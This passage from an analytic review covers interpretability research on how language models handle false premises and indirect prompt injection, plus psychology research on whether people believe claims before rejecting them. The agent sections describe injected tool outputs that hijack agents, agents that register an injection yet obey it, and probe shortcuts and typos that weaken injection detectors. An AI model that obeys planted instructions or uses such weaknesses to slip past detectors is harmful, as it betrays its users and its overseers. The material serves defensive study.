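The attention results at least come from the last token of the prompt, where the versions with and without the task could differ. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly that token attended to the false claim, adjusted for the prompt's length. In layers 3 to 11, this attention was about 0.6 times as strong with the task as without it. In layers 19 to 27, it was 2 to 2.3 times as strong. In the middle layers, the token's hidden states separated clearly into two groups, one for each version. Chen and colleagues infer that the task draws attention away from the claim in the early layers, that the middle layers commit the model to complying, and that attention returns to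 the claim too late to change the outcome.

That sequence is plausible, but the prompts in one group were all bare, while those in the other all contained task instructions. The groups may have separated because only one mentioned things like LaTeX. Comparing tasks in which the model corrected the claim with tasks in which it didn't would remove that difference. Chen and colleagues also observed the attention weights without changing them, so the early dip could be a side effect of the additional instructions.

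### Steering a model towards correction

Chen and colleagues did change the hidden states. From 30 separate pairs of prompts, they computed the average difference between the last token's hidden state in the bare version and in the task version:

d = average of [h(bare) − h(task)]

They scaled d to a length of ten and added it to the last token's hidden state at layer 11 each time the model generated a token. On the 134 premises, Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate rose from 0% to 58.2%. With an instruction to check facts in the system message instead, the rate was only 20.5%. In a smaller test on 20 premises, the model made corrections 50% of the time with the learned direction and 10% with a random direction of the same size.

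The correction rate started at zero because the researchers had selected premises that the model failed to correct. For this model, they also counted a reply as a correction if it expressed doubt but carried on with the premise. With stricter scoring, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 39.6% to 53.7%. Steering also lowered Qwen's score on 233 difficult exam questions from 77.6% to 61.0%.

Even so, the experiment shows that the model could still produce many of the corrections in the middle of the task, which the surprise measurements could not show. It is less clear what d represents. It points from prompts with task instructions towards prompts without them, so adding it may weaken the instructions, including any request to leave out extra comments, without affecting how the model judges the claim.

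Chen and colleagues' steering worked best about a third of the way up the network's 32 layers, and at the top it produced a correction in only one of 20 cases. Wen and colleagues found almost no effect that low in Qwen3-4B and a strong one at the top. Wen and colleagues replaced one hidden state in the prompt, while Chen and colleagues intervened at every generated token, which gave changes at a low layer many chances to take effect. The two studies also examined different behaviors. Their results give no reason to expect that models commit to an answer at a single depth.

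### Signals of injection in agents

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, to detect whether the latest tool output contained an injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it. On tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training, the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. Probes on two base models did about as well (0.964 and 0.945).

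An automated search then rewrote injections until they succeeded against two of the models, but the probes still detected them almost perfectly. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap. In nearly half of the 634 turns mentioned earlier, which come from the same study, the agent recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

They tried to close the gap by inserting a short passage about resisting injections at the start of the agent's reasoning whenever the probe flagged a problem. In difficult settings, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the passage at every turn worked about as well (3.6% and 0%), so the passage accounts for nearly all of the protection. Using the probe to decide when to insert it reduced the disruption to ordinary tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% of them this way, compared with 54.3%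 when the passage appeared at every turn.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, questioned what such probes detect. They applied the same training method to six open models. In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other moments in attacked conversations, so they differ from the attacks in position and how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length, and nothing from inside the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Testing on unfamiliar attacks doesn't expose this shortcut, because it works on the test data too.

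Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on harder comparisons and trained new probes on data that included matched harmless examples. The table shows the median share of cases flagged across the six models, in applications that appeared in the probes' training data.

| What the agent had just read | Standard probe | Probe with matched training |
|---|---|---|
| The same tool output without the injection | 80% | 17% |
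| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |
| The attacker's request as plain text | 98% | 96% |

The standard probes responded largely to the moment in the conversation and to anything that resembled an instruction. They also detected something about the injection itself, since they ranked an attack above the same moment without it 87% of the time. Matched training raised this to 98%. In applications absent from training, the probes with matched training still raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold they flagged only 58% of the plain-text attacks. The hidden states therefore contain information about injections, but less than the usual scores suggest.

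Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had earlier raised the same concern in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, a study of a model that reads screenshots of web pages. A probe detected pages with an injected banner almost perfectly, with an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's words with gibberish of the same length, font, colour and position. The probe could not reliably tell the real banner from the gibberish, so its near-perfect score may mostly reflect the presence of a banner.

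For injections in the text of a page, four numbers describing each step, including the prompt's length, perfectly separated attacked pages from clean ones, while the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. The comparison is unfair to the probes because one of the four numbers was how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, which is above zero only if someone has added an injection. The banner test had only 20 attacked pages, too few to show that the probe ignores meaning, and Li and colleagues warn against that conclusion. The title of a paper on the same experiment, *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, overstates what this evidence shows.

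Probes can also fail when the text changes in ways that barely affect the model's response. David, Fomin and LeVi, in *Latent Undertow*, found that about three ordinary typos per message lowered one injection probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points at a fixed false alarm rate of 1%. Such typos don't substantively change a model's response, so the response can't depend in any simple way on the quantity the probe measures. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text and found that standard cross-validation gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than testing on a dataset left out of training.

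### False premises in questions people really ask

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, compared several ways of identifying questions with false presuppositions in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The study used 1,000 questions that people had posted on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and half of them rested on a false presupposition. Using these questions avoided the clues that researchers may leave in the wording when they write false premises for an experiment.

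| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| The words in the question alone | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Hidden states | 0.69–0.78 |

Internal signals identified false premises better than any way of asking the model, but they were only moderately accurate. Their AUROC was 0.69 to 0.78, which means a readout ranks a sound question as more suspect than one with a false premise between a fifth and a third of the time. On a separate benchmark of unanswerable questions, readouts of hidden states scored 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier given only the text of the questions scored 0.87, so much of the near-perfect score evidently came from the wording.

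The models' hidden states carry some information about false premises, but the models mostly fail to report it when asked directly. This is almost the reverse of the Model S case, where the model could state the truth when the request came alone, but there was no good evidence that it marked the claim as false during the task.

The difference between registering a problem and committing to an answer affects what a warning can achieve. Without instructions to look for false premises, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of those in a test set of 240 questions. When Wagner told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the questions with false premises and 57% of those without. In one case it wrongly objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Giving the instruction only for questions that a probe flagged reduced the two challenge rates to 42% and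 14%.

About a quarter of the questions in the full collection have false premises. At that rate, roughly 30% of the model's challenges would be correct with the instruction alone, and 50% with the probe. A separate program can therefore make better use of the hidden states than the model does under the same instruction. Wagner didn't alter the hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses this information when it answers normally.

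### Reporting a wall and walking into it

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compared what a model can report with what it does in a much simpler setting, with no injections or false premises. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls and a locked door that needed a key to reach a goal. The researchers knew the true state of the grid and the best move at every step. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way. The reports came from separate runs on the same position, so they show what the model could say about the wall, but not necessarily what it represented when it chose its move.

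Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, to find out when it had settled on one. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text announced a decision, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically 523 tokens before the announcement. Changes of preference rarely followed a correction of fact. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with any of the model's six reports about the grid switching between right and wrong.

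"Halfway" here refers to a position in the generated text, while Wen and colleagues' "late" refers to layers. The two findings are compatible because a model can settle on a move early in its reasoning and still need most of its layers to produce each word.

Changing the reasoning text strongly affected the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues inserted part of the reasoning from a different decision, the model gave that decision's move an average probability of 60 to 67%, and its own original move 13 to 17%. Adding one sentence asserting that the second-favourite move was correct changed the choice every time when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice 9.6% of the time. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that a short passage in an agent's reasoning could prevent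 most attacks.

Changing hidden states had much less effect. A readout from the last 12 tokens of reasoning could predict fairly well how decided the model was (a rank correlation of 0.77). But pushing those hidden states towards a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, the same as a random push. Replacing all 12 hidden states with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues caution that being able to read information from a model doesn't necessarily make it possible to control the model's behavior. The contrast is less surprising given that the readout predicted how firm the choice was, while the edits tried to change which move the model chose. Other edits might have worked better.

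### Detecting a command without identifying its source

Hidden states reveal an injection almost perfectly, yet in role confusion the model treats the same text as the user's. These findings are compatible because they concern different properties of the text. The invented scores below show how both can hold.

| Text | Resembles a command | Resembles the user's words |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request for a summary | 0.9 | 0.9 |
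| The line asking for a poem about tulips | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Dana's news about the meeting | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A probe for injections is trained on tool outputs with and without a planted command, so it has to distinguish the second row from the third, and the first column is enough for that. To resist the injection, the model has to distinguish the second row from the first, which it can't do using the first column. If the part of the network that determines which commands the model follows relies mostly on the second column, the model will write the poem even though a probe can detect the planted line with near certainty.

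Another difference is that Dong and colleagues' probe reads one hidden state just before the agent replies, while a role probe reads the command's tokens. That state can encode that the email contains a command even if the role probe still classifies the command's tokens as the user's.

To investigate what their probes track, Dong and colleagues gave models 128 pairs of opposed statements about the current situation and compared the models' choices with the probes' scores. The statement that a prompt-injection risk was present was not the best match for any of the eight models. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. That statement identifies the source correctly, but the researchers wrote it for the model, and an agent reading an email while working isn't given such a statement.

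In the three models that attackers hijacked least often, the best match concerned the risk that injected instructions would influence the model's next action. Dong and colleagues suggest that an exposure signal protects a model better when it is tied to that action. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only eight models, which differ in size and training.

Some instructions in tool outputs are legitimate, such as those in a README that the user wants the model to follow. Others are harmless instructions to human readers, and Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes flagged 90% of these. To distinguish either kind from an injection, a model has to compare the instruction with what the user asked for, and a signal that only indicates the presence of an instruction doesn't include that comparison.

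## Whether people believe what they read before they reject it

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether people can understand a claim without believing it. Suppose someone reads that a meeting is on 12 May, then remembers that it is on the 14th. On the understanding-first account, which psychologists credit to Descartes, the reader first understands the claim without taking a position on it, then judges it true or false. On the acceptance-first account, which they credit to Spinoza, understanding a claim includes believing it. The reader briefly believes that the meeting is on the 12th and has to take a second step to reject that belief.

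Both readers end up with the right date, so their final answers can't show which account is correct. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the mind to a library to explain how an interruption could show this. In one library, staff put a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so an untagged book is one nobody has assessed. In another, they tag only the fiction, which saves work, but a new novel looks like nonfiction until somebody tags it. Interrupting the staff of the second library leaves some novels looking like nonfiction, while the nonfiction still looks like what it is.

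If people accept a claim before they assess it, interrupting them should leave them believing false claims but should not make true claims seem false. If they understand a claim before they accept or reject it, an interruption should affect true and false claims alike. Psychologists added the tags to these accounts. Neither Descartes nor Spinoza proposed them, as Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019) point out in *More evidence against the Spinozan model*.

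### Invented words, smiling faces and glarks

Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students they would learn some words of Hopi, a Native American language. The words were actually nonsense, so nobody could judge the translations from prior knowledge. Each student read 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", most of them followed by the word "true" or "false". In four of the 12 trials that counted, a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. In a test afterwards, students could answer that a statement was true or false, that they had received no information about it, or that they had never seen it.

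| Statement | Correct | Opposite answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, not interrupted | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| True, interrupted | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False, not interrupted | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| False, interrupted | 35% | 33% | 32% |

Interruption hurt memory for false statements but not for true ones, as the acceptance-first account predicts. The effect rests on few answers, though. Each student had only two interrupted false statements, or about 70 across all students, so a drop of 20 percentage points in correct answers amounts to about 14 answers. "True" answers rose by only 12 points. The two noncommittal answers rose by the other eight, which the account doesn't predict.

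The students might simply have guessed "true" when unsure. Gilbert and colleagues argue against this because students who misjudged a statement they had never seen more often called it false (8%) than true (3%). But students may guess differently when they remember a statement and have forgotten the verdict than when they have never seen the statement.

In a second experiment, 18 women watched videos of smiling men and learned which of them were really happy. A tone that the women had to classify as high or low interrupted some trials. Interruption lowered correct answers about the false smiles from 65% to 35%, while correct answers about the sincere smiles went from 60% to 65%. Learning that a smile was false before seeing it, rather than after, made no reliable difference. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people can't easily choose to start from disbelief, but this is a weak test because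 each woman saw only two interrupted false smiles, one identified as false beforehand and one afterward.

The women had only two possible answers, so 35% correct means that they called 65% of the interrupted insincere smiles sincere, the same share as for the interrupted sincere smiles. On average, they had retained nothing about which smiles were which and leaned towards answering "sincere". Either initial belief or guessing could produce that lean.

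The third experiment used no interruption. Students memorised facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then saw true and false statements about it. They judged some statements immediately and speed-read others, which they had to judge about ten seconds later. Students called false statements true 24.5% of the time if they had speed-read them first, compared with 16.9% if they hadn't. For true statements, speed-reading raised the share of correct judgments from 91.6% to 95.9%. The acceptance-first account predicts both increases in belief, but familiarity could also explain them, because people tend to find repeated statements more believable. Judging a statement the first time, instead of speed-reading it, made the second judgment more accurate, but that doesn't rule out familiarity, since students could remember their earlier answer.

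### Prison sentences based on false details

A memory test shows what people recall about a claim, which may differ from how they act on it. In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) therefore asked people to make a decision. Participants read crime reports that moved across a screen, with the text colour showing which statements were true and which were false. The false statements made the crime seem worse in some reports and more excusable in others. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in strings of numbers on the screen. Everyone then recommended a prison term of up to 20 years.

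*Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) reports that undistracted participants recommended average sentences of about 7.0 years when the false details made the crime worse and 6.0 when they excused it. Distracted participants recommended an average of 11.2 and 5.8 years. Distraction widened the gap from one year to more than five, almost entirely because participants gave longer sentences when the details made the crime worse. In another experiment, false information about a college student similarly affected how much participants liked the student when they read the information under time pressure.

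These results show that false information can affect a serious decision even when the reader has a way to discount it. They don't show when the reader began to believe it. Someone searching for the digit 5 may not notice or remember a sentence's colour, and would then treat the sentence like any other statement in a crime report.

Later studies found that false details influenced people's judgments and memory even without distraction (Pantazi and colleagues, 2018). In *Is justice blind or myopic?*, Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020) gave mock jurors and professional judges crime reports containing details openly labelled as false, and the details affected both groups. These results strengthen the case that people are bad at discounting false information. They fit less well with the explanation that people fail because they are interrupted, since these readers had time to reject the details.

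### The case for acceptance first

Gilbert and colleagues also made a theoretical argument based on perception. A driver who sees a dog in the road swerves before considering whether the dog is real, and someone who sees a mirage has to work to disbelieve it. An animal that checked everything it saw before acting would probably not survive long. If the system for understanding language evolved from the one for perception, it may work the same way, so hearing "There's a charging rhinoceros!" would resemble seeing one.

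The analogy with vision makes the account plausible but can't establish it. Speakers can lie for their own advantage, so people may have faced more evolutionary pressure to evaluate what others say than what they see.

Gilbert developed the account in *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991), which proposes that people understand and believe a claim in a single step, then make an effort to "unbelieve" it if it turns out to be false. The paper also predicts that people who have no way to assess a claim will act as though they believe it, even if nothing interrupts them.

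The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defended a strong version of this view in 2014. According to *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bongiorno, 2021), Mandelbaum holds that people can't consider a proposition without automatically and effortlessly believing it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. On this view, anyone who thinks about clouds being made of cotton candy believes it, at least for a moment.

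Mandelbaum argues that people know their own beliefs less directly than they suppose, so they could be wrong when they say they can think about cotton-candy clouds without believing in them. When asked whether they are prone to altitude sickness, for example, people usually work out an answer from past trips instead of looking up a belief. A mental state also counts as a belief partly because of the role it plays in reasoning and action, and people can't observe that role by introspection.

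The account also implies that people hold many contradictory beliefs, since they hear contradictory claims all day and are often too busy to reject them. Mandelbaum and other defenders accept this and propose that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, so a person can believe a claim in one fragment and its opposite in another without noticing the conflict.

These replies protect the account but make it harder to test. If a person can sincerely deny a claim and still believe it in some inaccessible fragment, the denial is no evidence against the account, so a defender has to say what the hidden belief would do. A more recent defence, *Belief*, says that people use information they accept under load as a premise in their inferences. Looking for such inferences is a better test than asking a memory question, although people also draw inferences from things they merely suppose. The prison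 sentences are stronger evidence of belief, because nobody should lengthen a prison sentence on the basis of a supposition.

Bongiorno lists other findings that appear to support the account. Fiction can change what people believe about the real world, warnings that a consumer claim is false can lead people to remember it as true, and repetition can make even statements that contradict well-known facts seem truer. These findings show that exposure to a claim can increase later belief in it, but this could occur even if the reader didn't believe the claim on first reading.

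### Claims that mean something when they are false

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in *Believe It or Not* (2005), suspected that the original results arose because learning that the claims were false gave people little information. A student who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor still knows almost nothing about what it is, whereas learning that someone doesn't own a television gives some idea of what that person is like. If the only way to remember a false claim is to store it with a note that it is false, the note is easy to lose. But a reader who learns that "This person is a liberal" is false can store "conservative" instead, without a note.

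They showed 20 students faces with statements that were true or false of the person, and sometimes interrupted the students after a statement by having them classify a tone. The earlier pattern appeared again for statements that were uninformative when false, such as "This person drinks tea for breakfast". For statements that were informative when false, interruption had no detectable effect on how well the students remembered that they were false. The difference between the two kinds of statement was statistically significant (p = 0.005).

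This result limits the original finding to a rather odd kind of claim, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem against the view that people believe statements before rejecting them. A defender of that view can say that the students briefly believed the informative statements, then rejected them too easily for a tone to interfere. All the interruption experiments have this weakness, because they measure how much effort it takes to reach the right verdict, and researchers have to infer from that what happened before.

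Hasson and colleagues' second experiment measured responses closer to the earlier moment. Sixteen students saw a face and a statement for four seconds, then decided as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. After "This person thinks that things turn out for the best", for example, the string might be "optimist". People recognise a word faster when something has just brought it to mind. If students treat an unverified statement as true, they should recognise "optimist" equally fast whether they know the statement is true or have yet to find out.

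Students took an average of 626 milliseconds to recognize a word after true statements, 698 after statements of unknown truth and 721 after false ones. This is direct evidence against Gilbert's prediction about claims that people can't assess. But recognition speed measures how readily a word comes to mind, not belief itself, and four seconds is long enough for an initial belief to fade. Students who knew that a verdict was coming may also have deliberately withheld belief, although they shouldn't have been able to if acceptance always comes first.

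### Claims that people can check

The invented vocabulary also prevented students from using anything they already knew. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) varied how much participants knew about the statements. Nadarevic and Erdfelder report that the acceptance-first pattern appeared for statements about which participants knew little, such as "Toothpaste contains sulfur". It disappeared for statements about which they had strong knowledge, such as "Soft soap is edible". The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* explains that people could recognise these as false quickly and easily even when distracted.

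Richter and colleagues concluded that people check claims against their knowledge fast enough to avoid accepting everything they read. Some later experiments support an automatic check of this kind, though Nadarevic and Erdfelder cite one that doesn't. If people check a sentence as part of understanding it, they can sometimes reject it without a separate, effortful step.

People can judge new claims in this way too. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, point out that most real-life claims have some degree of plausibility even when they are new. In an earlier report of this work, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (2019), they repeated the Hopi experiment with real-world statements. Participants mistook more false statements for true than the reverse when the statements were plausible, and more true statements for false when they were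 implausible.

This reversal is harder to explain on the acceptance-first account than a missing effect would be. If people initially believe every claim, a participant who forgets the verdict should still believe the claim, however strange it is. The results look more as if participants forgot the verdict and reconstructed it from the claim's plausibility. A defender of the account could reply that participants believed the implausible claims at first and judged them again during the test, but then the test is also weak evidence about whether they initially believed the plausible ones.

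### Separating memory from guessing

Nadarevic and Erdfelder had objected in 2013 that the share of correct answers mixes up memory and guessing. If m is the chance that a participant remembers the verdict on a statement, and g is the chance of guessing it correctly otherwise, then

share correct = m + (1 − m)g

A change in how participants guess can hide a loss of memory. The invented figures below assume that participants remember all the statements and can answer "true", "false" or "uncertain".

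| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Remember the verdict | 60% | 50% |
| Guess "true" if they don't | 25% | 40% |
| Guess "false" if they don't | 25% | 20% |
| Correct about true statements | 70% | 70% |
| Correct about false statements | 70% | 60% |

Interruption damages memory for "true" and "false" verdicts equally, but extra guesses of "true" make up for the loss on true statements, so the results look just like Gilbert's.

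The 2013 study tested memory for truth and falsity and did not measure initial belief. Participants read trivia statements from three people and later had to recall who presented each one. Some knew in advance that Hans always told the truth, Paul never did and Fritz did half the time. This knowledge improved their memory of which statements came from Hans and Paul by similar amounts, but their memory of which came from Fritz was much worse. If people marked only false claims in memory, Hans's statements should have had no such advantage.

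The 2019 experiments added an interruption. In the first, 65 participants read trivia statements and learned whether each was true, false or uncertain. Half of them had to respond to pictures while the verdict was on the screen. After correcting for guessing, Nadarevic and Erdfelder estimated that interruption lowered memory for "true" verdicts from 83% to 72% and for "false" verdicts from 87% to 70%. Interruption also raised the rate of guessing "true" from 13% to 23%.

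The second experiment used 86 participants and the invented Hopi words. The uncorrected answers resembled Gilbert's in that interruption reduced correct answers only for false statements, although the difference between true and false statements was not statistically reliable. With the correction applied, interruption reduced memory only for "true" verdicts, which neither account predicts. Nadarevic and Erdfelder suggest that people can mark claims as true or false but do so selectively, perhaps when the verdict is worth knowing. For example, "A monishna is a star" is useful only if it is true.

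Letting people answer "unsure" can also remove the effect. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, found that distraction increased "true" answers when participants had to choose between "true" and "false", but not when they could also say "unsure". Gilbert's Hopi test had a "no information" button, but it was for statements without a verdict, so a student who remembered seeing a verdict but had forgotten which one would still have had to guess.

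Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, ran a larger test and published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. They showed 208 participants 60 claims about invented products, most with a badge labelling them true or false and the rest with none. Most of the claims were true for half the participants and false for the other half. This let them test a third idea, that people mark whichever verdict they don't expect.

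When most claims were true, the estimated memory rates were 62% for "true" badges and 66% for "false" ones. When most were false, the rates were 61% and 57%. Neither difference was reliable. If people marked only falsity, they should have been unable to tell a claim with a "true" badge from an unchecked one. Expectations did affect guessing. When participants thought a claim had carried a badge but couldn't remember which, they guessed "true" about 70% of the time if most claims were true and 27% if most were false.

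Nadarevic and Bell cite two other recent studies that point against the acceptance-first account. In a 2021 study, people recollected "true" verdicts better than "false" ones, and in a 2023 study, distraction reduced recollection for true sentences. Bongiorno mentions an unpublished reply by Asp and colleagues defending the account.

Defenders of initial belief can also reply that someone could believe a claim immediately and still remember a later confirmation that it was true. These experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that people mark only false claims, but weaker evidence against initial belief itself. However, treating the original interruption results as evidence for initial belief depends on people marking only false claims, so the account loses much of its best support.

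### Presuming honesty and monitoring for reasons to doubt

People do tend to believe what others tell them, and two other theories explain this without assuming that understanding a claim includes believing it. Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, holds that people normally presume others are being honest, often without considering the alternative. They become suspicious when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, an incoherent story or a warning from somebody else.

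The presumption works because most communication is honest. If h is the share of messages that are honest, then

accuracy = h × (share of honest messages believed) + (1 − h) × (share of lies detected)

Suppose a listener believes 80% of honest messages and detects 30% of lies. In an experiment where half the messages are lies, the listener is right 55% of the time, which is close to chance. If 95% of messages are honest, as they might be in ordinary life, the same listener is right about 78% of the time. A tendency to believe others that looks like gullibility in the laboratory can therefore be useful in ordinary life, though it leaves people exposed to the occasional skilled liar.

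Dan Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that if listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until they no longer benefited from listening, and communication would break down. They infer that people must have ways of monitoring what they hear. Some of these assess the source, such as whether the speaker is competent and well disposed, and others assess the content, such as whether a claim fits what the listener already knows. They compare this to walking down a busy street, where people trust others not to bump into them but still stay slightly alert.

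On this view, a listener tentatively trusts a speaker in order to work out what the speaker means, and that trust becomes belief only if the listener's monitoring turns up no reason for doubt. Sperber and colleagues object that Gilbert's Hopi statements gave the students no basis for this monitoring, because the statements were irrelevant to them and they had no background knowledge to check them against.

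The theories differ mainly in when scrutiny begins. According to truth-default theory, it waits for a trigger, while according to epistemic vigilance, it runs all the time at low intensity. The results on background knowledge and plausibility favour some continuous checking of content, since distracted participants rejected the claim that soap is edible even without a warning. However, false details still influenced the mock jurors and judges despite explicit labels, so people evidently don't always discount information that fails a check.

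### What the human evidence supports

The claim that people automatically believe everything they understand has little direct support. The experiments behind it used small samples and mostly meaningless statements, and guessing could distort their measures. The apparent bias toward belief disappears when knowing that a statement is false is informative or when the reader has relevant knowledge, and it reverses when claims are implausible.

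There is better evidence for the weaker claim that people tend to treat a plausible statement as true when they know little about the subject, and that false information can influence their decisions even after somebody has labelled it false. This could happen because people initially believe whatever they read, but it could also happen if they understood a statement before accepting or rejecting it, presumed that speakers are usually honest and sometimes forgot a correction.

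To show that people believe a claim before they reject it, an experiment would have to detect belief within a fraction of a second of understanding, in a reader who then rejects the claim, and distinguish that belief from merely having the idea in mind. Of these experiments, Hasson and colleagues' word-recognition task comes closest. Its results went against the acceptance-first account, but it had 16 participants and measured them after four seconds.

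## Whether models accept first and reject afterwards

On the acceptance-first account, a person who reads a false claim believes it for a moment and rejects it in a later step. To apply this to a language model, we have to decide whether "later" means a higher layer, a later position in the text or a later step of written reasoning, because each meaning leads to a different prediction.

| Order | What the account predicts | What would count against it |
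|---|---|---|
| Layers | Lower layers treat a false claim as true, and higher layers correct this | Lower layers favour the truth or neither side, and higher layers bring in the falsehood |
| Tokens | The claim's own tokens mark it as true, even after a warning, and later tokens have to override that mark | The claim's tokens mark it as false or undecided |
| Written steps | Early steps build on the claim and later ones reject it, so cutting the reasoning short leaves false claims accepted and does no harm to true ones | Early steps question the claim and later ones go along with it |

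The account concerns what a model represents internally, whereas most experiments measure what it says or does.

### Lower and higher layers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) traced the effect of false examples through the layers of 11 older open models. They gave each model up to 40 worked examples of a task, such as labelling sentences as positive or negative, and then a new item to label. In one version, they swapped the labels so that every example was wrong in the same way. They found out which answer a middle layer favoured by converting its hidden state into word scores, using the step that the model normally applies to the top layer.

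In GPT-J, a 28-layer model from 2021, accuracy with correct and swapped labels was similar until about layer 13, then diverged. Skipping all layers after layer 16 raised accuracy with swapped labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, averaged over 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy with correct labels only from 65.5% to 64.0%. The other ten models also did better with false examples when stopped early. Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect to attention heads in the later layers that attend to the labels of similar examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J reduced the gap between correct and swapped labels by an average of 38.9%.

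The acceptance-first account predicts the opposite. If the higher layers had been correcting a falsehood that the lower ones accepted, skipping them would have caused more errors. But the middle layers did not reliably hold the right answer either, because when the model stopped at layer 16, its accuracy was still 16 points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones.

The studies by Wen and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues also suggest that a model can detect a problem in its lower layers and still go along with it in higher ones. Detecting an injected instruction is different from rejecting it, so these results don't show that models reject first and accept afterwards. The human theory is about someone who has already understood a sentence, but in a network the meaning of a sentence takes shape over many layers, and no particular layer marks where understanding is complete and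 belief could begin.

The swapped labels are also a poor match for a claim that somebody might believe. Forty consistent examples could mean that "positive" stands for "negative" in this task, in which case following them would be correct. To test whether models were simply learning new names for the categories, Halawi and colleagues used the labels "A" and "B" instead. On the dataset they tried, stopping early then no longer gave better than chance accuracy, so the ordinary meaning of the labels had mattered, but following the examples could still be correct.

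Finally, when a model reads a prompt, the software usually computes layer 1 for all the tokens, then layer 2 for all of them, and so on. The lower layers have therefore processed a warning at the end of a document before the upper layers have processed the claim at the beginning, which has no parallel in a person who reads a claim and then a warning.

### A warning after the claim

In the standard design, later text can't change the hidden states of earlier tokens, so a later warning that a document's claim is false leaves the claim's hidden states unchanged. When generating its reply, the model can draw on both the claim and the warning, and it may have learned to give the claim less influence when a warning follows it. If the claim appears again after the warning, the new copy can have different hidden states, but the original ones remain available.

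This design doesn't favour the acceptance-first account over the understanding-first one, even though it resembles Gilbert's library, where a novel looks like nonfiction until someone tags it. A later sentence leaves the claim's hidden states unchanged whether it confirms or rejects the claim. Choosing between the two accounts depends on how the network treats a claim that has not yet been confirmed or rejected.

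A model may not need a separate, later step to reject a false claim about a familiar fact. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, cite several studies in which researchers could tell from a model's hidden states whether a statement was true. A model may thus mark "London is the capital of France" as false by the end of the sentence. This resembles the finding that distracted people can still reject claims they know to be false.

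There is also some evidence for a neutral state, which the understanding-first account requires. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 16 open models to sort statements into true, false and neither, and found a third signal distinct from the other two. They also found that common truth probes did not transfer reliably to new data, so earlier results may depend on the statements the researchers chose. Because their own probes classify finished statements, a neutral result for some statements doesn't show that a model passes through a neutral state before judging others.

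If a warning comes before a claim, the claim's hidden states can reflect the warning. A good experiment would put the same warning before or after the same false claim, keep everything else fixed, and compare the replies and the claim's hidden states. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Phan and colleagues tested two defenses against injection, a reminder before a passage and a repeated question after it, but the two texts differed in content as well as position.

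The closest experiment varied the position of the claim instead of the warning. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) took 300 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven screening tests and added a note naming a wrong option, such as a message from another participant saying that the answer was B. Without a note, the error rate was about 1%. A bare note raised it to 10.9% when placed at the end of the system message and 21.7% when placed after the answer options, just before the model replied. When a persuasive false argument followed the note, the pattern reversed, and the error rate was 67.2% when the note came before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options.

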